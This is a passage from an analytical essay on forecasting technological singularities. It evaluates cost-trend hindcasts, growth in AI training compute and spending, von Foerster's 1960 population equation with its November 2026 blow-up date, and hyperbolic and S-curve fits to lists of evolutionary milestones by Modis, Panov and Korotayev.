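The table applies the formula to a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with shocks of 10% and 20 years of past data. The last column shows how far the error would shift the date when the cost reaches a given level.

| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.3 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | Factor of 1.5 | 4 years |
| 20 | Factor of 1.9 | 6 years |
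| 40 | Factor of 3.0 | 11 years |

Beyond 20 years, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend itself. The date is less sensitive to errors in performance when a technology improves quickly. If performance doubles every two years, a threefold error would shift the date by only about three years.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies and found that a single distribution described the forecast errors well once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. This let them attach probabilities to forecasts, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some of the technologies' trends had changed abruptly, but too few to make the forecasts useless.

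*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. The review also cites a comparison of forecasting methods for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

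### What the hindcasts leave open

These results seem to conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues. If progress depends on effort, how can a forecaster do so well by looking only at the calendar? The reason is that effort has usually grown steadily too. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied. Suppose that cost C follows Wright's law and cumulative production Q grows at a constant rate g:

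C = BQ⁻ʷ and Q = Q₀eᵍᵗ, so C = (BQ₀⁻ʷ)e⁻ʷᵍᵗ.

This is Moore's law, with costs falling at the rate wg. As long as production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast, so a good record for one supports both equally. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors also tend to be similar in size and in the same direction.

If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but more and more slowly under Wright's law, because each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last. Nagy and colleagues had few cases that could settle which law is right, since annual production rarely fell much in their data. Their hindcasts therefore show that cost trends are predictable while firms keep expanding production, but leave uncertain what would happen if firms stopped.

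The data also over-represent successful technologies. The economist William Nordhaus warns in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* that such laws work only for technologies that survive. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of continuous data, which excludes any product that failed early.

### Chips and spending in 2025 and 2026

Moore's law has held up well when measured by transistors per processor. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is an average of one doubling every two years over 53 years.

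But a processor can gain transistors without packing them more tightly. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, while Blackwell joins two pieces with 104 billion each. The total grew 2.6-fold in two years, but the number on each piece grew only 1.3-fold. Joining two pieces is an engineering achievement, but it also doubles the silicon in each processor.

AI developers have increased their computing power much faster than Moore's law alone would allow. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The computing a developer can use equals the money spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. By Kurzweil's figure, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7-fold a year. Spending must then have grown about 2.4- to 3-fold a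 year to account for the rest, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rose two- to threefold a year.

Cheaper computing therefore accounts for about a third of the doublings in training computation, and larger budgets for about two-thirds. This split is rough because Kurzweil's figure covers computing in general and a slightly different period. If the chips used for AI improved more slowly than his figure, spending accounts for a larger share. Spending on AI hardware was still rising in 2026.

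### What makes a trend technological

Computations per dollar counts as a technological trend because of what it measures, but its causes include research budgets, competition and a shared timetable. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares Moore's law to an economic law, which depends partly on how scarce things are or how hard they are to make, and partly on what people and institutions decide.

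A forecaster can still use such a trend to predict a date. The hindcasts show that this often works and that forecasters can state the likely error. But anyone who extends the curve is also predicting that people will keep increasing their effort. Communications of the ACM's *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future* calls human decisions the most underrated reason forecasts fail, because nobody can predict when people will decide or what they will choose.

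Some trends need much faster growth in resources than others to continue. The chip industry kept density doubling for over four decades by increasing its research effort by about 7% a year, doubling it every ten years. If spending on training the largest AI models continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would rise almost 100-fold in five years and almost 10,000-fold in ten. No industry could afford that for long. When spending growth slows, growth in training computation will fall towards the rate at which chips improve, unless developers find cheaper ways to get the same computation. A forecast based on training computation therefore also needs a forecast of investment, which can't be derived from the history of Moore's law.

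## The population equation that gave 13 November 2026

Hardware trends depend partly on how much people are willing to spend on research. Other forecasters have extended social trends instead. The best-known example is an equation for world population, which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in November 1960. They were writing about overcrowding and did not discuss intelligent machines. But their equation has a date at which growth becomes infinite, and later writers explained that growth by technology, so it became a model for singularity forecasts.

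### The data and the fit

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster's group thought people might be an exception. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster as a result. If the percentage growth rate rises with a power of the population N, then

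N(t) = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ,

where t₀ is the blow-up date. When k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to N and the curve is the simple hyperbola, dN/dt proportional to N². The best fit was very close to that:

K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87.

The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, which was too wide to support an exact day. The calculated date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

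The group also wrote that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the formula would break down for people too scattered to communicate.

Von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth must cause, Time reported. He didn't believe that the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues expected crowding rather than starvation, because technology had kept up with population through several revolutions and would probably do so for at least three more generations. Our great-great-grandchildren, they wrote, would be "squeezed to death". They wanted societies to set up a "peoplo-stat",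 a control mechanism to hold the population steady. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

### More people, more inventions

Von Foerster's argument about cooperation does not explain why the growth rate should rise in proportion to population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) describes a more exact mechanism, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 by combining two older ideas.

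One comes from Thomas Malthus: technology limits how many people the land can support. Let output be

G = TNᵅ,

where T is the level of technology and α is between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Output per person is TNᵅ⁻¹, which falls as N rises. Kremer assumed that population quickly adjusts until output per person is at a fixed level ḡ, at which births and deaths balance. Setting TNᵅ⁻¹ equal to ḡ gives

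N¹⁻ᵅ = T/ḡ.

In this model better technology leads to more people, and never to richer ones. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns it into a statement about growth rates:

(1 − α)(1/N)(dN/dt) = (1/T)(dT/dt).

The other idea is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. If each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use the result, technology's growth rate is proportional to population:

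(1/T)(dT/dt) = bN,

where b measures how inventive people are. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

dN/dt = [b/(1 − α)]N².

This is von Foerster's hyperbola with k equal to 1. Korotayev and Malkov give the example of a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. It then has ten times as many inventors, so its percentage growth rate is ten times higher. That rate applies to ten times as many people, so the population gains 100 times as many people a year.

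Inventions can only help people who hear about them, and for most of history the inhabitants of Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia didn't belong to one network of inventors. Korotayev and Malkov respond to this objection by arguing that most of the world's people did live in a connected region across North Africa and Eurasia. Crops, the wheel and ironworking spread through it, often within a few centuries. Tasmania had about 4,000 people, too few to make a difference to the world total.

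Rising seas cut Eurasia and Africa off from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania at the end of the last ice age, and Kremer used this isolation to test whether larger populations invent more. By 1500 the regions with the most land, and so room for the most people, had the most advanced technology. This supports the idea, but it can't show that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to population, and the blow-up date depends heavily on that proportion. Some forecasts of world economic output use the same feedback, and some lists of historical milestones give similar dates.

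### The forecast and the outcome

A common simplified version of the equation rounds k to 1 and the date to 2027, with N in millions:

N = 215,000/(2027 − t).

For 1960 this is 215,000/67, or about 3,200 million. The table compares it with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Simplified formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 7.9 |

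The simplified formula gives a population of about 1.6 trillion on 13 November 2026, and the original gives infinity. The UN's 2024 projections give about 8.3 billion for that date.

The forecast's error took decades to appear. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but that data up to 2010 no longer supported the model.

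"Ahead of schedule" is true of the original formula but not of the simplified one, which already overestimated the population in 1960. The next table shows when the original formula reaches each billion, to the nearest year, and when the world population did so according to UN estimates made at the time.

| Population | Original formula | UN date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1965 | 1960 | 5 years early |
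| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 | 6 years early |
| 5 billion | 1990 | 1987 | 3 years early |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 | 3 years late |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 | 11 years late |
| 8 billion | 2004 | 2022 | 18 years late |

Part of the population's early lead over the formula existed from the start, because the fitted curve was about 7% below the actual population in 1960. The lead was shrinking well before 1987. From 1974 to 1987 the population grew by 25%, while the formula predicted about 33%.

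Growth rates showed much earlier that the formula was failing. Under the original formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.6% in 1964 to 2.5% in 1987. Instead it peaked at about 2.2% in the mid-1960s and fell to about 1.8% by 1987. Umpleby was right that the population was ahead of the curve, but it had been growing too slowly to stay ahead. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) already described world growth as slowing and projected that it would stop in about 100 years. That is close to the UN's current forecast of a peak in the mid-2080s.

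### How firm was the date?

Other researchers have fitted similar curves to different data and found quite different dates. Korotayev and Malkov used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years 1 to 1973. A simple hyperbola fitted these data with an R² of 0.9991 and gave a blow-up date of 2014, which is outside von Foerster's margin of error even though the two data sets cover much the same period. When they used the square of the time remaining, R² fell by less than 0.003, to 0.9963, but the date moved 51 years later, to 2065.

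R² is also misleading here because the most recent populations are so much larger than the rest that they dominate the result. A curve can have an R² of 0.999 and still be badly wrong for most of recorded history. For the year 1, the curve that gives 2014 implies about 81 million people, roughly a third of Maddison's estimate.

Yakovenko avoids this problem by plotting one divided by the population, which should fall in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. Using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he finds that it did so only from about 1700 to 2000. He divides the whole record into four periods:

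| Period | Type of growth | Blow-up date if it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential | None |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Slightly faster than exponential, then slowly hyperbolic | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Fast hyperbolic | 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | None |

The 2030 date is close to von Foerster's, so the original fit described three centuries of growth well. But the 3130 date undermines the claim about Elizabeth I. On these estimates, a forecaster with perfect data up to 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

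The reason is that the growth "constant" changed around 1700, when the number of people added each year, for a given population, became about four times as large. Yakovenko attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and points out that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere then rose in proportion to population until 2000. The timing fits, but carbon dioxide and population would both rise with industry whether energy or new ideas drove the growth. In Kremer's equation, the same jump would mean that people suddenly became more inventive, which the model does not explain.

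Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method, calculating growth rates from 206 population figures. They find that von Foerster's equation works well for about 290 years of the industrial era, with a blow-up date of 2026. They place the break about six decades ago, much earlier than Yakovenko does. The two results are compatible because a fall in the growth rate takes decades to bring the population clearly below the curve.

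### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko also replaces the blow-up with a peak. His formula for recent centuries is approximately

N(t) = C/√[(2030 − t)² + 32²],

where C is 2.63 × 10¹¹. Long before 2030 the 32² hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term is zero, and the population reaches its maximum of C/32, or about 8.2 billion.

Yakovenko chose a timescale of 32 years to fit the slowdown since 2000. He argues that this makes sense because a population can't keep changing on a timescale much shorter than a human life. That is a reasonable argument that growth had to slow, but it doesn't show that the population must then shrink. The formula is symmetrical around 2030, so it makes the population fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a curve that also starts as a hyperbola but levels off instead. Yakovenko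 rejects it because its underlying hyperbola blows up in 2000 or 2007, which doesn't match the data before 2000.

The predicted peak is already in doubt. The formula gives a population of about 8.2 billion in late 2026, growing 0.3% a year. The UN gives 8.3 billion, which is above the predicted maximum, growing more than 0.8% a year. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but only by about 30 million in 2023. For the population to peak in 2030, an annual surplus of about 70 million births over deaths would have to disappear in four years. He notes that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier, and may do so again, but its central forecast still puts the peak more than fifty years later than his.

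### Why growth slowed

The main cause of the slowdown was the demographic transition. As countries develop, better food, sanitation and medicine first reduce the death rate. Birth rates remain high for a while, so the population grows quickly. Then couples begin to have fewer children, and growth slows. After the Second World War, death rates fell rapidly across Asia, Africa and Latin America, which is why the world population at first grew faster than von Foerster's equation predicted. Birth rates fell later, from an average of about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.2 today.

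Fertility fell for several reasons. Women who spend longer in education tend to marry later and have more opportunities for paid work. Parents with higher incomes often choose to have fewer children and spend more on each. When most children survive, couples also need fewer births to have the family they want. Modern contraception made it much easier to limit births, although fertility in France was falling long before modern contraceptives existed. Demographers disagree about how much each factor mattered.

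This contradicted the Malthusian half of Kremer's model, which assumed that people turn every improvement in technology into a larger population while income per person stays the same. Once families used some of the gains to become richer and had fewer children, technology could advance without population keeping pace. Kremer accounted for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth falls at high incomes.

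The other half of the model may still hold. If population levels off at N*, the equation for technology becomes

(1/T)(dT/dt) = bN*,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Technology would continue to improve, but without a blow-up date. If new ideas also become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in the chip industry, even exponential growth would require more researchers. So the failure of the population forecast removes one reason to expect infinite technological growth in 2026, though it doesn't rule out a technological singularity by some other route.

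By 1960, demographers had already described the transition in Europe and North America, where birth rates had fallen decades earlier. This was not visible in the world total, which combined countries where growth was slowing with others where deaths had only just begun to fall. According to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, demographers criticised the equation almost at once for its suspicious simplicity and its lack of a supporting model. Their own methods were more accurate. In 1958 the UN used separate assumptions about births and deaths to project a population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, while the original hyperbola gave 6.9 billion. The actual population was about 6.2 billion.

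### Did the equation predict a change of regime?

Korotayev and Malkov defend the forecast by arguing it really meant that a pattern of growth many centuries old was about to end, not that the population would become infinite. The pattern ended within a few years of the forecast's publication.

The equation could not hold until 2026. The growth rate it predicts reaches 4% a year in about 2002, and births alone have rarely increased any country's population faster than that, so hyperbolic growth of the world population had to stop by around the end of the century. This was a useful warning in 1960, because it meant that a trend that had lasted for centuries had at most about forty years left.

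But von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to support the same growth for at least three more generations unless societies deliberately controlled their numbers. Instead, the growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, about sixty years before the blow-up date, although the equation required it to keep rising until then. If this counts as a success for the equation, so would almost any departure from the curve before 2026.

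The equation also did not predict what would replace hyperbolic growth. The outcome was closest to the remedy the group had proposed, since the average family now has just over two children. Some governments used compulsion, most notably China with its one-child policy, but in most countries family size fell because millions of couples decided to have fewer children, without anything like a "peoplo-stat".

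## Lists of evolutionary milestones: the same record fitted by two curves

Von Foerster's group used about two thousand years of population estimates. Other researchers have looked for acceleration over billions of years by listing major events in the history of life and civilisation and measuring the time between them. These lists cover evolution as a whole, and technology is only the latest part of it. One researcher fitted a curve to such a list and found that the curve becomes infinite in 2029. Another fitted a different curve to the same list and concluded that change had peaked in the 1990s.

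### How Modis and Panov compiled their lists

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compiled the better-known list from thirteen sets of milestones. His sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a museum timeline and a list from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The thirteen sets contained 302 events in total, which tended to cluster around certain dates. Modis treated each cluster as one milestone, which gave him 28, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. Some clusters are odd mixtures, such as one that combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests.

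Modis later acknowledged that some of the data were weak. One list had no dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and plotted the other 27 milestones. One axis showed how long ago each milestone occurred and the other showed the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line. Kurzweil took this as evidence that biological evolution and human technology belong to one accelerating process.

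The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list, which he presented in Moscow in 2003 and published in 2005. It has 20 entries, which he called biospheric revolutions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The others include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the beginning of farming.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

The milestone rate is one divided by the time between successive milestones. Modis counts his dates back from the year 2000. He puts the wheel and writing 4,907 years ago, and democracy and the Greek city-states 2,437 years ago. The gap is 2,470 years, so the milestone rate was

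1/2,470 ≈ 0.0004 a year.

He puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years ago, and a cluster of modern physics, radio, cars and aeroplanes 100 years ago. The rate between them was

1/125 = 0.008 a year,

which is about twenty times higher.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calculated the rate after each milestone and looked for the curve that fitted best. For Modis's list it was

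rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. For Panov's list it was about 1.9/(2027 − t). Both curves had an R² of about 0.999. These are hyperbolas, and their blow-up dates are very close to von Foerster's.

The formula for Modis's list places each milestone roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029, so infinitely many would fit before that date. The table compares some of the gaps between milestones in the list with those given by the formula.

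| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Actual gap to the next (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 487 million |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

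Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential. Korotayev points out that an exponential has no blow-up date, and that Kurzweil's book includes a diagram of a hyperbola a few pages after the milestone charts. Korotayev (2025), in a version of the analysis republished in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports that an exponential fits Modis's list far worse than a hyperbola does, with an R² of 0.28. The rate roughly doubles with each new milestone, and in that sense Kurzweil was right. But the milestones come faster and faster, so the growth is hyperbolic in calendar time.

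Korotayev does not expect a singularity in 2029, however. He compares the milestone curve with world population, which also grew hyperbolically until growth began to slow several decades before the blow-up date. He thinks the pace of evolution has also begun to slow, and that the blow-up date marks an inflection point after which the long-term trend is deceleration. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, also expects the trend to break, and hopes slower change will give societies more time to deal with the side effects of new technology.

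This conclusion comes from the comparison with population, so it is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the rate and population behave alike. It doesn't follow from the equation, in which the rate rises all the way to 2029.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis had already reached a similar conclusion by fitting a different curve. He assumed that a milestone is more important if it brings more change, or if a longer time passes before the next one:

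importance = change × time to the next milestone.

He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important. If importance is always I, and ΔT is the time to the next milestone, the change that a milestone brings is

ΔC = I/ΔT.

Modis calls this change an increase in complexity. Setting I to 1 makes it equal to the milestone rate, so he and Korotayev used the same numbers. But he never measured complexity separately. The formula gives the milestone that groups DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy more complexity than the origin of life only because less time passed before the next milestone.

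Modis plotted these values against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. A rate that doubles with every milestone is an ordinary exponential on that scale. He compared the exponential with a bell-shaped curve, which is the growth rate of an S-curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth* notes that the data could represent either the first half of an S-curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

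The two curves differ noticeably at only one past milestone, the cluster around 1950 that includes DNA and nuclear energy. The exponential predicts the next milestone about 29 years later, but the gap in Modis's list is 45 years. The bell-shaped curve fits this last point better. A better fit at one point is weak evidence for choosing between a singularity and a slowdown, and Modis admitted that the argument from the fit was weak.

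The forecasts, however, were very different. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, repeats the dates from his original analysis:

| Milestone number | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The S-curve has its midpoint in the 1990s, so the gaps between milestones lengthen afterwards in roughly the same way they shortened before. On this curve, the gaps between the next five milestones are 45, 68, 124 and 245 years. The most recent gaps, going backwards, were 45, 50, about 125 and about 315 years.

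### Are there only S-curves?

Modis also preferred the S-curve because he thinks every exponential eventually turns into one. He titled a section of his 2012 chapter "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". He calculates that the two curves differ by 15%, enough to tell them apart clearly, once growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, which is then only about seven times higher. From examples such as US oil production, he concludes that a trend with a serious effect on society can still grow at most 14-fold.

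He also thinks societies limit runaway trends without anyone deciding to. From the mid-1920s, car accidents killed about 24 in every 100,000 Americans a year for several decades, even though the number of cars rose greatly. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS deaths would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. Later figures matched his prediction well until 1995, after which new medicines reduced AIDS deaths.

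The AIDS forecast was a success, but the method has also failed badly. In 2012 Modis expected transistor counts per processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off, and by 2024 the largest processors had far exceeded that limit. When he fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by 2700, which he called closer to fiction than to science.

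In the 2024 paper, Modis also argues from physics that the world's complexity will rise and fall like that of cream stirred into coffee. The mixture is simple at first, becomes complicated as swirls form, and is simple again once the cream has spread evenly. But the cup of coffee is a closed system, and Modis himself describes the world of the milestones as open. Life on Earth can keep becoming more complex for as long as the Sun supplies it with energy. Even if complexity must eventually decline, the analogy gives no reason to expect the decline to begin around 2000.

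### How the milestone forecasts have fared

The exponential forecast failed. It predicted five milestones between 2009 and 2021 and an infinite amount of change soon afterwards. In a 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the three milestones due by then had appeared. In the 2024 paper, he still saw nothing since 1995 comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

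Korotayev's formula allows slightly more time, predicting milestones after the internet (1995) in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. If we accept Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone, the hyperbola has broken down too, as Korotayev expected. But a defender of the hyperbola could propose the deep learning breakthrough for 2012 and the Covid-19 pandemic for 2020. Including a pandemic would be consistent with Modis's list, which has the Second World War and the fall of Rome.

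The S-curve forecast did better, though it has also missed. In 2020 Modis suggested that the milestone forecast for 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counted AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet, so the right kind of event arrived at least eight years earlier than forecast.

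The early arrival also counts against Modis's claim that change has passed its peak. If we date the AI milestone to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the gap since the internet is about 28 years, the shortest in the list. By Modis's formula, the internet then brought about 1.6 times as much change as the cluster before it. Change was still speeding up after the 1990s, when it should have begun to slow according to his curve.

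Modis has since refitted the curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. It now peaks "around our times", and he expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) writes that the rapid rise in novelty may soon begin to slow, whereas in 2002 he wrote that the rate had already reached its maximum. He may be right this time, but for more than twenty years he has placed the peak close to the time of writing. People who fit S-curves often predict the end of growth too early, and this looks like another example.

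### Why such lists fit a hyperbola so well

Modis and Korotayev both had to rely on lists that people made with hindsight. We know much more about the last few centuries than about any few centuries in the Stone Age, so we notice more events in them. A historian would find it much easier to name five turning points since 1400 than five between 40,400 and 39,800 BCE.

Modis himself wrote that older events fade from memory, and that this alone could explain the crowding of milestones near the present. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of Facebook or the internet.

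Fading memory could produce a hyperbola as well as a general impression of acceleration. Suppose that a historian lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. If T is how long ago each event occurred, the gap that follows it is always 0.9T, so

rate = 1/(0.9T) ≈ 1.11/T.

This is a perfect hyperbola, and its blow-up date is the day on which the historian made the list. A historian who did the same in 1500 would get a singularity in 1500. More generally, if each milestone leaves a fraction q of the previous time remaining, the gap is (1 − q)T and the rate is

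[1/(1 − q)]/T.

Any list with dates evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale gives a hyperbola, whatever the events are. In one version of Modis's list, agriculture began 19,200 years ago and people learned techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. Korotayev's version swaps these two dates, and the curve is exactly the same.

A hyperbola would fit even irregular dates quite well. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time between that event and the end of the list. When a list covers ten billion years with only 27 events, the rate has to rise enormously towards the present. If we scattered the same number of dates at random on a logarithmic scale, a hyperbola would typically fit them with an R² of about 0.96.

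Modis's list is more regular than that, and his method may be part of the reason. He identified his milestones as peaks in a histogram with logarithmic time intervals. Events that are close together on this scale merge into one peak, so the milestones end up more evenly spaced.

A high R² is also very weak evidence for any particular blow-up date. A million years ago, the curve is almost the same whether it becomes infinite in 2029 or 2129. Only the few milestones since the Renaissance can distinguish the two dates, and they have little weight in a fit that covers ten billion years. Moving the blow-up date to 2129 and refitting the curve to Modis's list lowers R² only from 0.9989 to about 0.998.

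### What the two independent lists add

Korotayev, too, has many complaints about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their events. But he began to take the lists seriously when he found that both gave almost the same equation, even though the two men had worked without knowing of each other.

Korotayev compared the sources Modis and Panov used. Modis relied on works in English. Of the 30 references in Panov's original Russian article, 18 were to Russian scientists, nine were to Western works in Russian translation and three were to works in English. None of them appears in Modis's bibliography. Korotayev used the Russian version because Panov's English version added articles from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used.

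The lists themselves also differ. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis's list has ten milestones and Panov's has seven, and few of them match.

This is good evidence that neither list copied the other, and that the hyperbola doesn't depend on one person's taste. But Modis and Panov could have the same bias without sharing any sources, since both lived at the end of the twentieth century and knew much more about recent history than about the distant past. If hindsight makes people space their milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, both lists would give a hyperbola that goes to infinity soon after 2000, even if the events were completely different. The large differences between the events could even count against Korotayev, because we would expect more of them to match if both lists recorded the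 same real turning points in evolution.

A list from another period would be a better test, because its author would have a different idea of what was recent. The closest example Korotayev gives is from 1909, when the American historian Henry Adams tried to date a singularity from human history. One version of his calculation gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, and another gave 2025. Adams used his own method, so the earlier date only hints that the result may depend on when the author is writing.

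The acceleration is still evident without a list of milestones, since farming took thousands of years to spread and the internet took a few decades. The lists are much weaker evidence for an exact hyperbola, or for the date on which it would reach infinity, than for acceleration in general.

### Can a model explain the curve?

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) tried to derive the hyperbola from a general process. They started from the theory of the adjacent possible, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and others developed. In this theory, new things arise as combinations of existing ones, so each addition increases the number of possible combinations.

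Suppose that M elements exist, and that a combination of i elements succeeds at a rate proportional to αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. Larger combinations are then less likely to work. With three elements there are three single elements to modify, three pairs and one triple, which contribute

3α + 3α² + α³ = (1 + α)³ − 1.

With M elements the total is (1 + α)ᴹ − 1. When M is large the −1 hardly matters, so the number of elements grows approximately as

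dM/dt = ν(1 + α)ᴹ = νeᵝᴹ,

where ν sets the timescale and β is the logarithm of 1 + α. If we write ρ for the milestone rate dM/dt and differentiate again, we get

dρ/dt = βρ²,

which is the equation for a hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues estimated β as 0.513 for Modis's list and 0.608 for Panov's.

The derivation shows that a simple process could produce the curve, but not that it did. Bellina and colleagues write that they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, which is why they allowed every possible combination. They also estimated β from the milestone dates themselves, so the good fit is not an independent test. An independent test would count the combinations that succeeded in biology or technology and check whether they gave the same β.

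Their blow-up dates differ from Korotayev's. For Panov's list they got 2016, give or take three years. Panov himself had calculated 2004 from the same list, and Korotayev 2027, so three methods have given dates spread over 23 years. For Modis's list they got 2058, give or take 18 years. But they counted his dates back from 2020, when he had counted from 2000, which puts the internet milestone in 2015 instead of 1995. Correcting the mistake moves the blow-up date to about 2038.

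### Does the blow-up date mean anything?

Bellina and colleagues argue that the blow-up date results from treating time as continuous, when real milestones happen one at a time. A model that moves forward in separate steps gives a finite number of milestones at every date, so it has no singularity. They used this version to forecast Modis's next two milestones for 2045 and 2065, the second of which is after the continuous version's blow-up date. With the corrected starting year, the forecasts become 2025 and 2045.

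The corrected date of 2025 is close to the arrival of AI, but one match means little when the estimated blow-up date is uncertain by 18 years either way.

The step-by-step forecast also does not completely remove the singularity. In their calculation, each step lasts until the next milestone, and the rate then rises by a factor of 1 + β, or about 1.5, so the gaps are 45, 30, 20, 13 years and so on. They add up to only about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would still occur by about 2083.

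The blow-up disappears if every step has a fixed length, such as one year. But once the rate in this version reaches two milestones a year, it passes 50 trillion a year within six years. That rate is finite but no more believable than an infinite one. The model needs some limit on growth, and Bellina and colleagues acknowledge leaving such limits out.

Their criticism of Korotayev's reading of the date is more convincing. Nothing in the equation slows growth near the blow-up date. A slowdown would come from external limits, such as a shortage of resources, and could begin at any time, so the blow-up date alone doesn't indicate when it will start.

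### Do milestones and population follow the same process?

Korotayev argues that it is no coincidence that the milestone rate and world population follow similar curves. He relies on a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew by about the same factor, between 2.5 and 2.8, from each of Panov's human milestones to the next. If the factor is α (not the α of the combination model), the population at milestone n is

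N = kαⁿ,

where k is a constant. If population also follows the hyperbola N = C/(2027 − t), we can combine the two equations and solve for n:

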